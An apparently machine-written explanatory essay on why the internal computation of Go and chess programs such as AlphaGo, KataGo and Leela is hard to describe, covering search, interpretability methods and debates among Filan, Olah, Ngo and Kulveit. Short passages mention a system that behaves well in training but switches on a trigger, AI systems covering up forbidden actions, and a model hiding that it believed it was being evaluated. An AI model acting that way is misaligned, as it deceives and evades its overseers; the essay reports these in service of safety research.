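# Why the internal computation of game-playing AI is hard to describe between the weights and the goal

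## What is known about how AlphaGo chooses a move, and what is not

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence company, built it and published its design in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none, becoming the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

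Engineers can list every multiplication and addition that leads AlphaGo from a board position to a move, and they can state its goal, which is to pick moves that are likely to win. A Go teacher explains a move differently, for example by pointing out that one group of stones was in danger, that an obvious capture would have failed, and that the urgent point was therefore somewhere else. Nobody has an explanation of that kind for AlphaGo, and researchers have only fragments of one for its successors. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether a full explanation exists, and about whether anyone needs one before trusting a system with more at stake than a board game.

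### What Go asks of a player

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A connected chain of stones comes off the board when opposing stones fill every empty point next to it, and no move may recreate an earlier position. At the end, each player counts the points that their stones occupy or surround, the second player adds a bonus, typically 7.5 points, and the higher total wins.

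A beginner can learn the rules of Go in minutes and still have no idea where to play. Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), an essay on the history of computer Go, describes the difficulty as one of balance. Stones must be close enough to stay in contact but far enough apart to claim ground quickly. Moves near the edge secure territory early but give up influence over the rest of the board. Even capturing a large group can be a mistake if those stones no longer matter to either side.

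No program can calculate every possible game of Go. Silver, Huang and colleagues estimate that a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. The Go figures imply a number of possible games about 360 digits long. A program therefore has to ignore most moves and evaluate most positions without playing them to the end, and AlphaGo has a neural network for each of these tasks.

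### The networks and the search

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. In AlphaGo, most layers then replace any negative sum with zero. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time so that the outputs move closer to the desired outputs.

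AlphaGo's policy network has 13 layers and gives each legal move a probability. Its input is 48 grids that mark where the stones lie, how many empty points touch each chain, how long ago each stone was played and several other facts that follow from the rules. The grids also record the results of a hand-coded check for "ladders", capturing sequences that can run right across the board. Silver and colleagues trained the network on about 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, a site where people play online, to give a high probability to the move the human expert had chosen. On positions held back from training, the best version's first choice matched the human's 57 per cent of the time, compared with the previous record of 44.4 per cent. The published dimensions of the version that played Fan Hui imply about 3.9 million weights and 1.4 billion multiplications for each position.

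The team then copied this network and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself, adjusting its weights to make the winning side's moves more likely. After a day of this training, the copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original.

The value network is built similarly, with 14 hidden layers, but it outputs a single number, an estimate of who will win. When the team trained it on whole human games, it memorised results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same outcome. So the team generated some 30 million games of self-play and took only one position from each.

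AlphaGo also judges positions in a cruder way, using rollouts, which quickly play the game out to the end and record the winner. A small policy picks the moves by matching small patterns of stones. It predicts human moves only 24.2 per cent of the time, but it takes 2 microseconds to pick a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

Ordinary program code combines these parts in a tree search, an explicit exploration of possible continuations. The code starts from the current position and follows promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet explored further. It scores that position by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of a rollout with equal weight. Then, for each move on the path to that position, it adds one to the visit count and updates the average score. Once a position has enough visits, the code adds it to the tree and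 stores the policy network's probabilities for the moves available there. After many thousands of these passes, AlphaGo plays the move from the current position with the most visits.

AlphaGo's designers measured which policy network worked better in the search, but their explanation was a guess about what the two networks had learned to do. The 2016 paper reports that the search worked better with the original network, trained to imitate humans, than with a copy trained further by self-play, even though the copy beat the original in more than four games out of five. Silver and colleagues write that this was "presumably" because humans pick a diverse range of promising moves, whereas the self-play network had learned to concentrate on a single best one.

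### What the later programs changed

In 2017 DeepMind replaced this design with AlphaGo Zero, which was simpler and much stronger. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program learned without human games, only by playing itself, starting from random moves. AlphaGo Zero also dropped the rollouts and hand-made input features, and merged the two networks into one that outputs a probability for each move and a value for the position. The shared part of this network has 39 layers in the smaller version and 79 in the larger.

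AlphaGo Zero trains in a loop. The network guides a search, which usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the search's choices and its estimate of who will win is closer to the game's actual result. The improved network guides the next round of searches. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

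Search adds a great deal to AlphaGo Zero's strength, but the network also plays well without it. Silver and colleagues rated the larger version with and without search on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. With search, it rated 5,185. The network alone, playing its most probable move after a single pass with no exploration by outside code, rated 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of the complete 2015 program, which used search and beat the professional Fan Hui.

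AlphaZero extended the method to other games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained separate networks for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with one algorithm and almost the same settings. The changes to the method were small. For instance, the value output had to allow for draws, and the program no longer relied on a Go board looking the same when rotated. AlphaZero played a 100-game match against Stockfish, then the champion chess program, and lost no games.

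DeepMind did not release these systems, so most outside research uses open successors. For Go, the main one is KataGo. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) trained it to the top level of earlier open programs with about a fiftieth of the computation that Facebook's comparable program had needed. Part of the gain came from extra outputs that predict the final score and the eventual owner of each point on the board. Wu reasoned that a map of ownership helps training by locating the region the network misjudged, which a win or loss alone does not do. The map also shows human readers which groups the network predicts will survive, but the calculation behind each prediction remains as obscure as before. Volunteers still train KataGo, and in August 2026 the project began moving its main training run to transformers, the type of network that language models use.

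Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), the chess counterpart, made the same switch from convolutional networks to transformers earlier. In its older convolutional networks, like AlphaZero's, each layer passes information only between neighbouring squares. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that information about the corner square a1 therefore needs at least seven layers to reach h8. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, and its attention heads can carry information directly from any square to any other. Without search, the project's best transformer plays about 270 Elo points better than its best convolutional network. The layout is also convenient for studying the network's internals, because the activations are already sorted by square.

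### One step of the search, by hand

The search code in AlphaGo Zero needs a rule for deciding which move to look at next. For each legal move it computes a score and follows the highest:

score = Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the probability the network gave the move before the search. N is the number of times the search has visited the move, and ΣN is the total for all moves from the same position. The constant c sets how much weight goes to exploring. The part after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the network rated highly but the search has rarely visited. This bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, so the choice eventually depends on Q.

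Take c = 1 and a position with 100 visits so far, which makes the square root 10. Three moves have received all the visits. (The last tenth of the probability is spread so thinly over the other legal moves that none of them competes.)

| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.40 | 60 | 0.40 × 10 / 61 ≈ 0.066 | 0.586 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.30 × 10 / 31 ≈ 0.097 | 0.597 |
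| C | 0.45 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.20 × 10 / 11 ≈ 0.182 | 0.632 |

The search explores C next, although C has the lowest average. If the new evaluations leave that average at 0.45, C will get three visits in a row before its bonus shrinks enough for B to overtake it. If time ran out now, the program would play A, which has the most visits.

Anyone with the code and the weights can check all of this to the last decimal place. The 0.45 is the mean of ten numbers that the network put out for ten positions, and it corresponds to a winning chance of about 72 per cent. In the smaller AlphaGo Zero, the network computes each of those numbers through 42 layers of arithmetic, which anyone can also check. But the millions of intermediate numbers are unlabelled, and the arithmetic doesn't give a reason for C's value. C might leave a group short of room, or it might win a fight in the corner but lose the initiative,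 and the calculation doesn't show which of these, if either, is the explanation.

### Three descriptions of one program

The example separates three kinds of account. A low-level description presents the system as numbers and arithmetic: weights, activations, multiplications. A high-level description gives its goal or overall function, such as "it picks moves likely to win". An intermediate description would state which problems the system solves on its way to the output, by what steps, and how they fit together. Those smaller problems are subproblems, questions whose answers the system uses in answering the larger one, such as whether a group of stones can escape capture. (Whether anyone could count them is a dispute of its own.)

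People wrote the code for AlphaGo's tree search and can explain each line, so an intermediate description of the search already exists. We still lack such a description of what the network computes when the code calls it.

Small pieces of an intermediate description exist for some networks. The Lc0 team examined one attention head that seems to track which enemy pieces can move to a given square, and found that it wrongly treated a knight on d4 as able to reach f6. They believe the head relies on a heuristic, a rule that usually gives a good answer without working out the consequences. In their account, the network's information about f6 includes the fact that some black knight and some black bishop can reach it. The head then picks out black knights and bishops standing a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away, without checking that each piece is at the right kind of distance for its type,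 so it includes the knight on d4, which is a bishop's move from f6. This account identifies a subproblem, gives steps for solving it and explains a particular error. However, the team inferred it from pictures of attention, and it covers one head in a network with hundreds.

The neuroscientist David Marr, who studied vision, drew a distinction that helps locate this gap. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that fully understanding any information-processing system requires answers at three levels: what the system computes and why, what algorithm and representations it uses, and what physical hardware it runs on. An answer at one level leaves the others largely open. For example, knowing that a cash register computes sums does not settle whether it adds digits from the right and carries, or whether it uses gears or transistors.

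AlphaGo's goal belongs to Marr's top level and its chips to the bottom one. The weights are harder to place. They are not hardware, since the same weights give the same moves on different chips. Strictly speaking, the list of multiplications is a complete algorithm. But a description at Marr's middle level also includes what the numbers represent, which the list doesn't show. So the missing part of the middle-level description is mainly what the operations inside the network mean in terms of Go.

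Older programs had little or none of this gap. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions with an evaluation function that people had designed. Silver and colleagues describe how programs of this family work, using the 2016 version of Stockfish as an example. Experts write down features of a position, such as the material on each side, the pawn structure, the safety of the king and the mobility of the pieces. Each feature gets a weight, set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the evaluation is the weighted sum. If such a program prefers one position to another, an engineer can print the terms and see which made the difference, such as king safety. The terms alone don't explain a move, which also depends on a search through a vast number of positions, but each term has a name and was included for a purpose.

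The same approach worked poorly in Go. GnuGo, the best-known program of the hand-written era, had separate modules for openings, invasions, capturing races and endgames, so its source code was practically an intermediate description. Modern Descartes puts it at the 25th percentile of casual players and attributes its weakness to treating groups as either safe or unsafe, when strong play depends on degrees of safety. The same essay puts AlphaGo Zero's network, without search, at the 99th percentile of human players. Hand-written programs don't fail in every game, since one beat the world champion at chess. But newer designs do rely less on code that people can read and more on a network that they can't. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and compensated by using its network to choose better which lines to examine.

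### Probes, patching and ablation

Researchers who want to describe the computation between the weights and the goal have to infer it from the network's activations. They mainly use three techniques, all of which have examples in chess.

A probe is a small model that predicts a particular fact about a position from a network's activations. To train one, researchers run the network on many positions, record its activations, and label each position with the fact. They keep the probe simple because a powerful one might compute the fact from the activations even if the network had not. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes a probe trained on Leela's activations that predicts the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy, in puzzles where the network finds a single best line.

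Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in a given part of it. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. In a chess puzzle where White should play a knight to g6 and then mate with a rook on h4, Jenner and colleagues replaced the middle-layer activations for h4 with those from a slightly altered position, and the network gave the knight move a lower probability. This is part of the evidence that some networks plan ahead internally, without tree search.

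The second input should be similar to the first. If the two positions differ a lot, nearly all activations differ too, and copying them over reveals nothing in particular. Jenner and colleagues therefore changed one square or piece at a time, and kept only the changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected that of a smaller, weaker version of the network. They wanted to isolate what only the stronger network can do.

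In ablation, a blunter method, researchers switch off a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and measure how much the network's performance drops. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) applies ablation to single links between squares within an attention head to find out which squares the head mainly takes information from.

The three techniques can give different answers about the same network. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the network uses it. Patching tests whether the network uses the information, but it can miss an effect that many components share, because changing one component at a time may barely change the output. In the 2025 chess study, for example, probes found information about the opponent's coming moves, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that the network's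 own choice depended on that information.

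## The view that the missing description exists and should be recovered in full

Some researchers think that fragments like these are parts of a complete intermediate description of the trained network, perhaps an extremely long one, and that people should recover all of it before they rely on the network for anything dangerous. In his 2021 blog post *Challenge*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan gave this view a concrete goal by daring readers to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go.

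### The challenge and its two tests

Filan started from the fact that many people were trying to build human-level AI out of neural networks, while hardly anyone understood the computation inside the best ones. He thought it would be easier to begin with a specific system than to work out in the abstract what understanding is. He chose KataGo, then the best Go program available to the public. Contestants could instead use a stronger private program, or a more readable one of their own as long as it was the best.

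Filan had several reasons for choosing Go. Go programs plan, so an account of one has to cover planning as well as the patterns its network detects. A contestant would also have to say what it means for a program to know something, a question that is easy to put off when discussing understanding in general. Contestants could build on existing Go theory, including the symmetries of the board and exact results about the last moves of a game. The best program also keeps changing, which limits the time available to explain it. An explanation of last year's champion would not win, although Filan promised a "silver medal" for explaining any program that had been the best at some point after the challenge. When KataGo moved to transformers in August 2026, anyone who had spent five years working out its convolutional layers would have had to redo much of the work.

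Filan gave two examples of what a successful contestant could do. One is to predict how the program will respond to an unfamiliar strategy without trying it out, such as mirror Go, in which a player answers each move by playing the point directly opposite it across the centre of the board. The other is to write a new program that plays just like the original, without copying its numbers. The ban on copying matters because anyone can download KataGo's weights without learning anything about Go. Rewriting the program is the harder test. Filan thought contestants could probably use a computer program if they had written it themselves, so someone who had rewritten KataGo could predict its response to mirror Go by playing against their own version.

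### What it would mean to know what a program knows

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that Filan had used the word "know" so broadly that it had no definite meaning, and asked him to restate the challenge without it. Ngo argued that on some readings the task is hopeless, like turning an athlete's ingrained instincts into a list of statements. Filan answered that the list should cover the instincts, but could contain entries such as "it's a good idea to do x in case y". Ngo thought this sounded like a revival of "good old-fashioned AI", in which people write a system's rules by hand.

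A finished description might well resemble GnuGo's source code, but GnuGo's programmers had to think up their rules, and the rules were too crude. A contestant would be reading rules off a network that already plays well, so if the rules are accurate, a program that follows them should play well too. Ngo's objection is stronger on length. Even the original AlphaGo's policy network has millions of weights, and a list of rules that covered everything it does might be no shorter.

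Filan had no argument that the list would be manageable. He thought the work would need a "massive heroic effort", would have been surprised if it took less than ten person-years, and said he had no private information that made success more likely than it seemed. Ngo said he was being unusually critical because several plans for AI safety had come to depend on optimism about interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. Filan's answer is a fair reason to attempt the challenge, but it doesn't justify a safety plan that needs the attempt to succeed.

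Ngo also suggested defining knowledge of X as having a mental model that matches reality fairly well and from which X can be extracted fairly easily. He accepted that a trained AlphaZero network knows a lot about Go, much as a dog knows a lot about running, but denied that the program that trains it knows the rules, even though that program contains a simulator of the game. By this definition, a network does not know a fact that is very hard to extract, even if it relies on that fact. A developer concerned about safety would still want to find it.

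The reader ESRogs raised a different difficulty, that a program can start out knowing little and learn more as it computes. Filan answered that a contestant should find out what the program always knows and have a quick way to find out what it knows at a given moment. This suits AlphaGo's design, because its weights stay fixed during a game while its search gathers new information about the current position.

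One person doesn't have to hold all of this in their head, either. Another reader, Nisan, imagined a question-answering system that could correctly explain any move, position or principle as the program understands it. Nisan also wondered whether a one-year course could teach professional players what the program had learned, and Filan liked the idea.

### Whether anyone could predict or rewrite the program

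Donald Hobson, who also commented on the post, doubted that "fully understanding" has a clear meaning even for a square-root routine. One person might know that the method works, another might be able to prove how quickly it approaches the answer, and a third might predict every rounding error. Filan agreed that the standard was unclear. Hobson then gave reasons to think that nobody could meet a strict version of it.

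His first reason is that there is no general way to find out what an algorithm will do except to run it. If no method can produce the Go program's moves with drastically less computation, and the program does far more arithmetic than a person could, then no person can work out exactly what it will play. Filan replied that contestants need to understand only one program, not every possible algorithm, and that he would accept an inexact description of the program's response if it captured all the relevant details.

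That concession keeps the prediction test usable. People often know something about an output without knowing the output itself. Anyone who understands a sorting routine knows, before running it on a million names, that the names will come out in order. Similarly, someone might predict that a program playing mirror Go will take the centre point once the copying starts to put it at a disadvantage, whatever moves come before. But someone has to decide which details are relevant, and might leave out the one that later causes harm.

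Hobson also suggested that the program might have memorised a huge number of rules like "in this situation, move here", too many for a person to consider. Filan recalled that networks have a different learning curve when they memorise random data, which suggested to him that normal training does something other than memorise. He was more confident that someone could train a top program that doesn't rely on such rules. Neither reply shows that KataGo works without them.

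The objection to the rewriting test is that some details of a program are arbitrary. Hobson imagined a second team training a program like AlphaGo with slightly different layer sizes, different example games and a different random seed, the number used to generate the random starting weights. The new program would play about as well but would often choose different moves. If the original prefers one of two equally good moves because of its random seed, no principle of Go will explain the preference.

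Filan did not answer this point directly. If "just like" means move for move, even a very good copy would fail the test. Suppose a rewritten program agrees with the original on 99 per cent of moves and the disagreements fall at random. One side plays about 75 moves in a typical game, so the chance that the copy matches the original for a whole game is 0.99 to the power of 75, or about 47 per cent. The rewriting test must therefore allow some disagreement, and Filan did not say how much.

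### Mechanistic transparency

Go was practice for a larger aim that Filan calls mechanistic transparency. He had been writing about it since at least June 2018, when the Center for Human-Compatible AI published the notice *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*. A system is mechanistically transparent to people who understand its internal structure well enough to state the algorithm it runs, and so to know how it behaves on any input. Most research on explaining AI aims only to explain why a system gave a particular output for a particular input. Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, is mechanistically transparent, but a student who shows their working in an exam is not, because the working on one question doesn't reveal how the student will tackle the next.

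A reader asked Filan to compare two chess players' explanations of their moves. A human says they moved the queen forward to be more aggressive, with no checkmate in view. A program reports that it examined 918,912 moves and countermoves and chose the one with the smallest possible loss. Filan thought the human's answer was better for spotting mistakes about chess, while the program's was better for spotting mistakes in how the player thinks, such as not reading far enough ahead. He also thought the program's answer was less likely to have been made up afterwards.

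Filan wants this kind of understanding because developers cannot test a system in every situation it will meet. *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* (2020) gives the example of a system that has to handle whatever the chief executive of Amazon might face, which no simulation could cover. Other people may also change their behaviour to exploit the system once it is in use. Some inputs cannot be produced in advance, such as the two prime factors of the 617-digit number RSA-2048, which nobody knew when Filan wrote. A system could behave well throughout training and then act differently when it was given the correct factors. Its developers could not discover this by testing, but they might discover it by reading the algorithm.

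Filan sees transparency as a way to filter out dangerous systems before release. Developers would inspect a system to find out whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try to, and he assumes they would hold it back if a simple check revealed the danger. The inspection has to work from facts available before the system runs, because it may be too late once someone has seen the system behave dangerously. It also has to rest on a trusted algorithm, so Filan rules out using one machine learning system to explain another unless people have already made the explaining system transparent and verified it.

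It is unclear whether anyone would pay for a full description. A reader of *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* said that, despite a lot of training in computer science, they did not understand laptops in that much detail, even though engineers design laptops to be understood. Filan answered that only a system's developers need to understand it this well, and that as far as he knew, laptop developers could. The reader said they would be shocked to find a single person who could trace how a laptop loads a website, down to the logic gates. They also said that even if a network divided neatly into modules, a fully understood system might cost 100 times as much as an unexplained one.

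The laptop is a mixed example. No one can trace the whole machine, but engineers who each know one layer can usually find a fault by working together. That works less well for a safety check, which has to catch problems nobody has noticed yet, including any that arise where the layers meet. Filan's best answer to concerns about the effort required was that image recognition, the subject of most of the detailed work at the time, may be an unusually messy task. He thought planning was much more likely to involve crisp algorithms that people can write down mathematically. Game-playing programs are a good place to test this claim about what networks learn. He conceded that the whole approach might fail, because it may be impossible to extract the necessary information from a typical network in a practical amount of computing time.

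### Olah's case for understandable parts

Filan mostly argued that the description is worth looking for. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, had evidence that at least some of it exists. Evan Hubinger set out Olah's position in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), and Olah confirmed that the account was pretty accurate.

Olah compares the task to reverse compilation, which turns a program's machine code back into source code that people can read. He accepts that the result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which has millions of lines of code. Wei Dai, a critic of this approach, expected "spaghetti code" that no team could untangle. Olah's confidence came from years of studying image networks one neuron (a single unit in a layer) at a time. Many neurons responded to something meaningful and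 combined in ways that made sense. For example, his team found that several networks detect dogs facing left and dogs facing right separately, then merge the two into a detector for dogs facing either way. Olah thought researchers could understand the whole network if they were willing to inspect every neuron.

He also wanted the recovered code to be faithful to the network. Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's at OpenAI, suggested under evhub's post that a readable version could count as faithful if it replaced the original with no loss of accuracy. Researchers could then round the weights and delete any that made no difference. This standard would deal with Hobson's random seed, because a rewritten Go program would not have to reproduce every arbitrary preference. But it is too lenient for Filan's purpose, because two programs can be equally accurate overall and still differ in the few rare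 situations he was worried about.

Olah expected stronger networks to be easier to understand, up to a point. He thought that very simple models are readable, but slightly larger ones rely on confused concepts because they lack the capacity for the right ones. As networks approach human ability, he expected their concepts to become clearer, and beyond it to become clear but alien. His evidence was that InceptionV1, an image network, was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. When a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero would fall, Olah said he could only speculate. He supposed that it had concepts human players lack, and hoped that people could learn them with effort. Since AlphaGo Zero with search plays far better than any human, it falls in the range where he expected understanding to get harder, so success with image networks is weak evidence that it can be understood.

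If people could learn such concepts, they could use AI as a microscope, as Olah's colleague Nick Cammarata put it. They would train a system to predict something, rather than let it act, and then look inside to see what it had learned. Olah compared using Google Translate with having access to all the knowledge of language implicit in it.

Filan checked this hope against the case of Go about a year after evhub's post appeared. Players had learned a good deal from watching programs play, especially about corner openings, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from looking inside a program. Researchers did not even know whether the networks had discovered the mathematical theory of the late endgame, which should be one of the easiest things to look for because people already have it in exact form. Filan could not tell whether the method had failed or too few people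 had tried it. He also doubted that inspecting neurons by hand would work for much larger networks.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Two of the leading interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind described how their team had shifted over the previous year from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well.

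The case for understandable parts revived in October 2026, when Cammarata, by then at the AI company Goodfire, published the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". One of the best-known counterexamples to his view had been a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed an arbitrary mixture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, because it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's two directions separately and estimated that about 90 per cent have one main job.

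Cammarata's earlier work at OpenAI, in 2023, was far less encouraging. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. He now finds a single main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. With a sample of that size, chance could shift the figure by about four percentage points either way, which is small compared with the change. The more serious doubt is about what counts as one meaning, and Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the work but warned against treating 1.7 and 90 per cent as measurements of the same thing.

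*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire removed the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a type of language model that uses only part of its network for each input, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent. If so few neurons matter at a time, researchers have less to trace. They would still have to explain how the neurons work together, because a correct label for each one may not show what they do in combination. Nanda's example, in the Hindustan Times report, is a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires alongside a representation of socks.

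On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of direction in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons are that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, that investigators need to know what the systems were "thinking" at the time, and that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These reasons concern what safety work needs now, so they don't show whether a full description exists or how hard it would be to recover.

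Earlier in 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, presented a method for translating activations into text. The method trains one copy of a language model to describe a set of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Nothing in the training directly rewards faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. This approach differs sharply from what Filan had in mind, which would have required making the translating models transparent first.

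## The view that the most important part has no short description

Filan and Olah both hoped that enough work would make a network readable. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks this is extremely difficult for the most important part of AlphaGo. His essay *Limits to Legibility* (2022) is mainly about how people reason. Some of his readers wanted everyone to make their reasoning legible, which means writing it down so that others can follow it. Kulveit agreed that society would benefit from somewhat more of this, but he thought pushing for it too hard would make individuals reason worse, and he used AlphaGo to explain why.

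### Explanations chosen after the fact

An engineer can explain part of why AlphaGo rejected a move by showing the sequences of boards that its tree search examined. The most important part of the reasoning, the network's score for the position at the end of each sequence, can't be shown this way. Kulveit compares this score to a "feeling" about how promising the position is. It depends on what the network learned from a huge number of games, and he sees little prospect of tracing a particular feeling back to particular games.

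Kulveit also warns that it would be easy to produce a convincing explanation that had nothing to do with the real one. Suppose the network gives a position a good score. Engineers could write code that plays the position out many times, picks a few games that end in a win, and displays them as the reason. But the network had already produced the score, and the code chose those games because they agreed with it. If 700 of 1,000 games end in a win and 300 in a loss, the code could justify a good score with three wins or a bad score with three losses. The viewer would learn almost nothing about where the score came from. (The sequences in AlphaGo's normal search are different, because their results do affect its choice of move.)

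Kulveit suspects that human minds often work like this, with one process reaching the conclusion and another supplying the arguments. He imagines someone who feels that a certain person wouldn't benefit from Getting Things Done, a system for organising tasks. When pressed for a reason, they mention research they read about on Twitter, and when told the studies are weak, they give in. But the feeling came from meeting about a hundred similar people on courses, so they have dropped a well-founded judgement because someone refuted a poor argument for it.

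Kulveit would prefer them to admit that they can't explain the feeling, and to say what experience it is based on and how often similar feelings have been right. The equivalent for AlphaGo would be a description of its training games and its results. This is useful, but a track record is mainly evidence about situations like those it covers, and Filan wanted transparency for the situations that developers can't test.

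Requiring a player to justify its moves can also change which moves it plays. Kulveit argues that a Go grandmaster who had to play whichever move was easiest to justify would become a much weaker player. He expects the same of AlphaGo if it spent far more of its computing time on tree search and less on the network. He gives no measurements. AlphaGo Zero's ratings show that tree search, the legible part, makes the program much stronger, but they don't settle whether he is right, because the comparison with and without search doesn't hold total computing time fixed. Explanations weaken play only if they influence which moves the program chooses, and researchers can avoid this by letting it play as usual and studying the network afterwards.

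### Too many parts and too many interactions

Wei Dai's objection applies even if researchers can turn a network into pseudocode, which is informal code meant for people to read. He expected a system with human-level general intelligence to have so many modules, with so many interactions between them, that no team could understand the result. The number of pairs that might affect each other grows faster than the number of modules, from 499,500 pairs among 1,000 modules to nearly 50 million among 10,000. Programmers limit these interactions by restricting which modules can communicate, but training that rewards only good results imposes no such restriction.

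Dai's objection applied to systems that developers train only to be capable, so it does not rule out training them to be understandable as well. Filan thought it plausible that developers could steer training towards simpler networks. He also thought that intelligence has a fairly simple mathematical core, and pointed to progress in areas such as probability theory. A reader replied that the simple theories need far too much computation to use directly, so understanding a real system mostly means understanding its shortcuts.

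Go illustrates the reader's point. Perfect play has a short description: follow every possible game to the end and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. No computer can do this, so AlphaGo uses a network with millions of weights as a substitute. Filan answered that shortcuts can have a mathematical core too, as they often do in the study of algorithms. That is true, but nobody has shown that the shortcuts in a Go network have one.

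In the comments on evhub's post about Olah, Dai raised a separate doubt. Networks deal in continuous quantities, while code such as the Linux kernel works in discrete steps, so he couldn't see how one could be a faithful version of the other. Gabriel Goh replied that people can also understand numerical algorithms such as SIFT, a hand-designed method for finding distinctive points in an image. His answer seems right, which leaves the number of parts as the more serious problem.

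### Whether knowledge of Go can be compressed

Lillicrap and Kording argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that Go may have no short description. Lillicrap had helped build AlphaGo. They compare Go with noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules for unbeatable play. Nobody knows how many rules unbeatable Go would need. They believe that a player who has learned only a small number of rules would still improve a lot by learning the rest. They note that people have long tried to distil Go into instructional books, largely without success.

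A winning strategy can have a short description even when a game can unfold in a huge number of ways. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps. With enough objects, the number of possible games is astronomical, but a one-line calculation still finds a winning move whenever there is one. Nobody has found a similar calculation for Go as a whole, which is evidence, though not proof, that none exists.

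Lillicrap and Kording argue more broadly that capable networks are hard to compress because the world is full of arbitrary facts. Adults know, for instance, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, which nobody could work out from general principles. This is a good reason to expect a network that recognises images to need a long description, but it doesn't apply to AlphaGo Zero, whose knowledge of Go comes from a short set of rules, a fairly short training program and an enormous amount of computation.

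In principle, AlphaGo Zero's network already has a short description, because anyone who ran the same training program with the same random numbers would get the same weights. Lillicrap and Kording think the training procedure is the part people currently understand best. But this description doesn't explain why move C, in the earlier example, had an average value of 0.45. A useful description has to be short enough to read and spare the reader from repeating the computation.

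Kulveit's point about the huge number of past games doesn't show that the description must be long either. AlphaGo's policy network has far fewer weights than it had training positions, so it can't have stored a copy of each position. Networks sometimes compress their training data much further. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training data for a long time, then abruptly becomes good at new cases, typically as its internal complexity falls. However, well-known demonstrations of grokking use small problems that have a short rule to discover, such as modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces), and Go may not have such a rule.

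### Looking for a description that was known to exist

Even if a short description exists, researchers might not recognise it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this by applying methods from neuroscience to a computer chip, the MOS 6502. Chips from its family ran the Apple I and the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) were connected, and built a simulation accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record or change anything in the simulated chip, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

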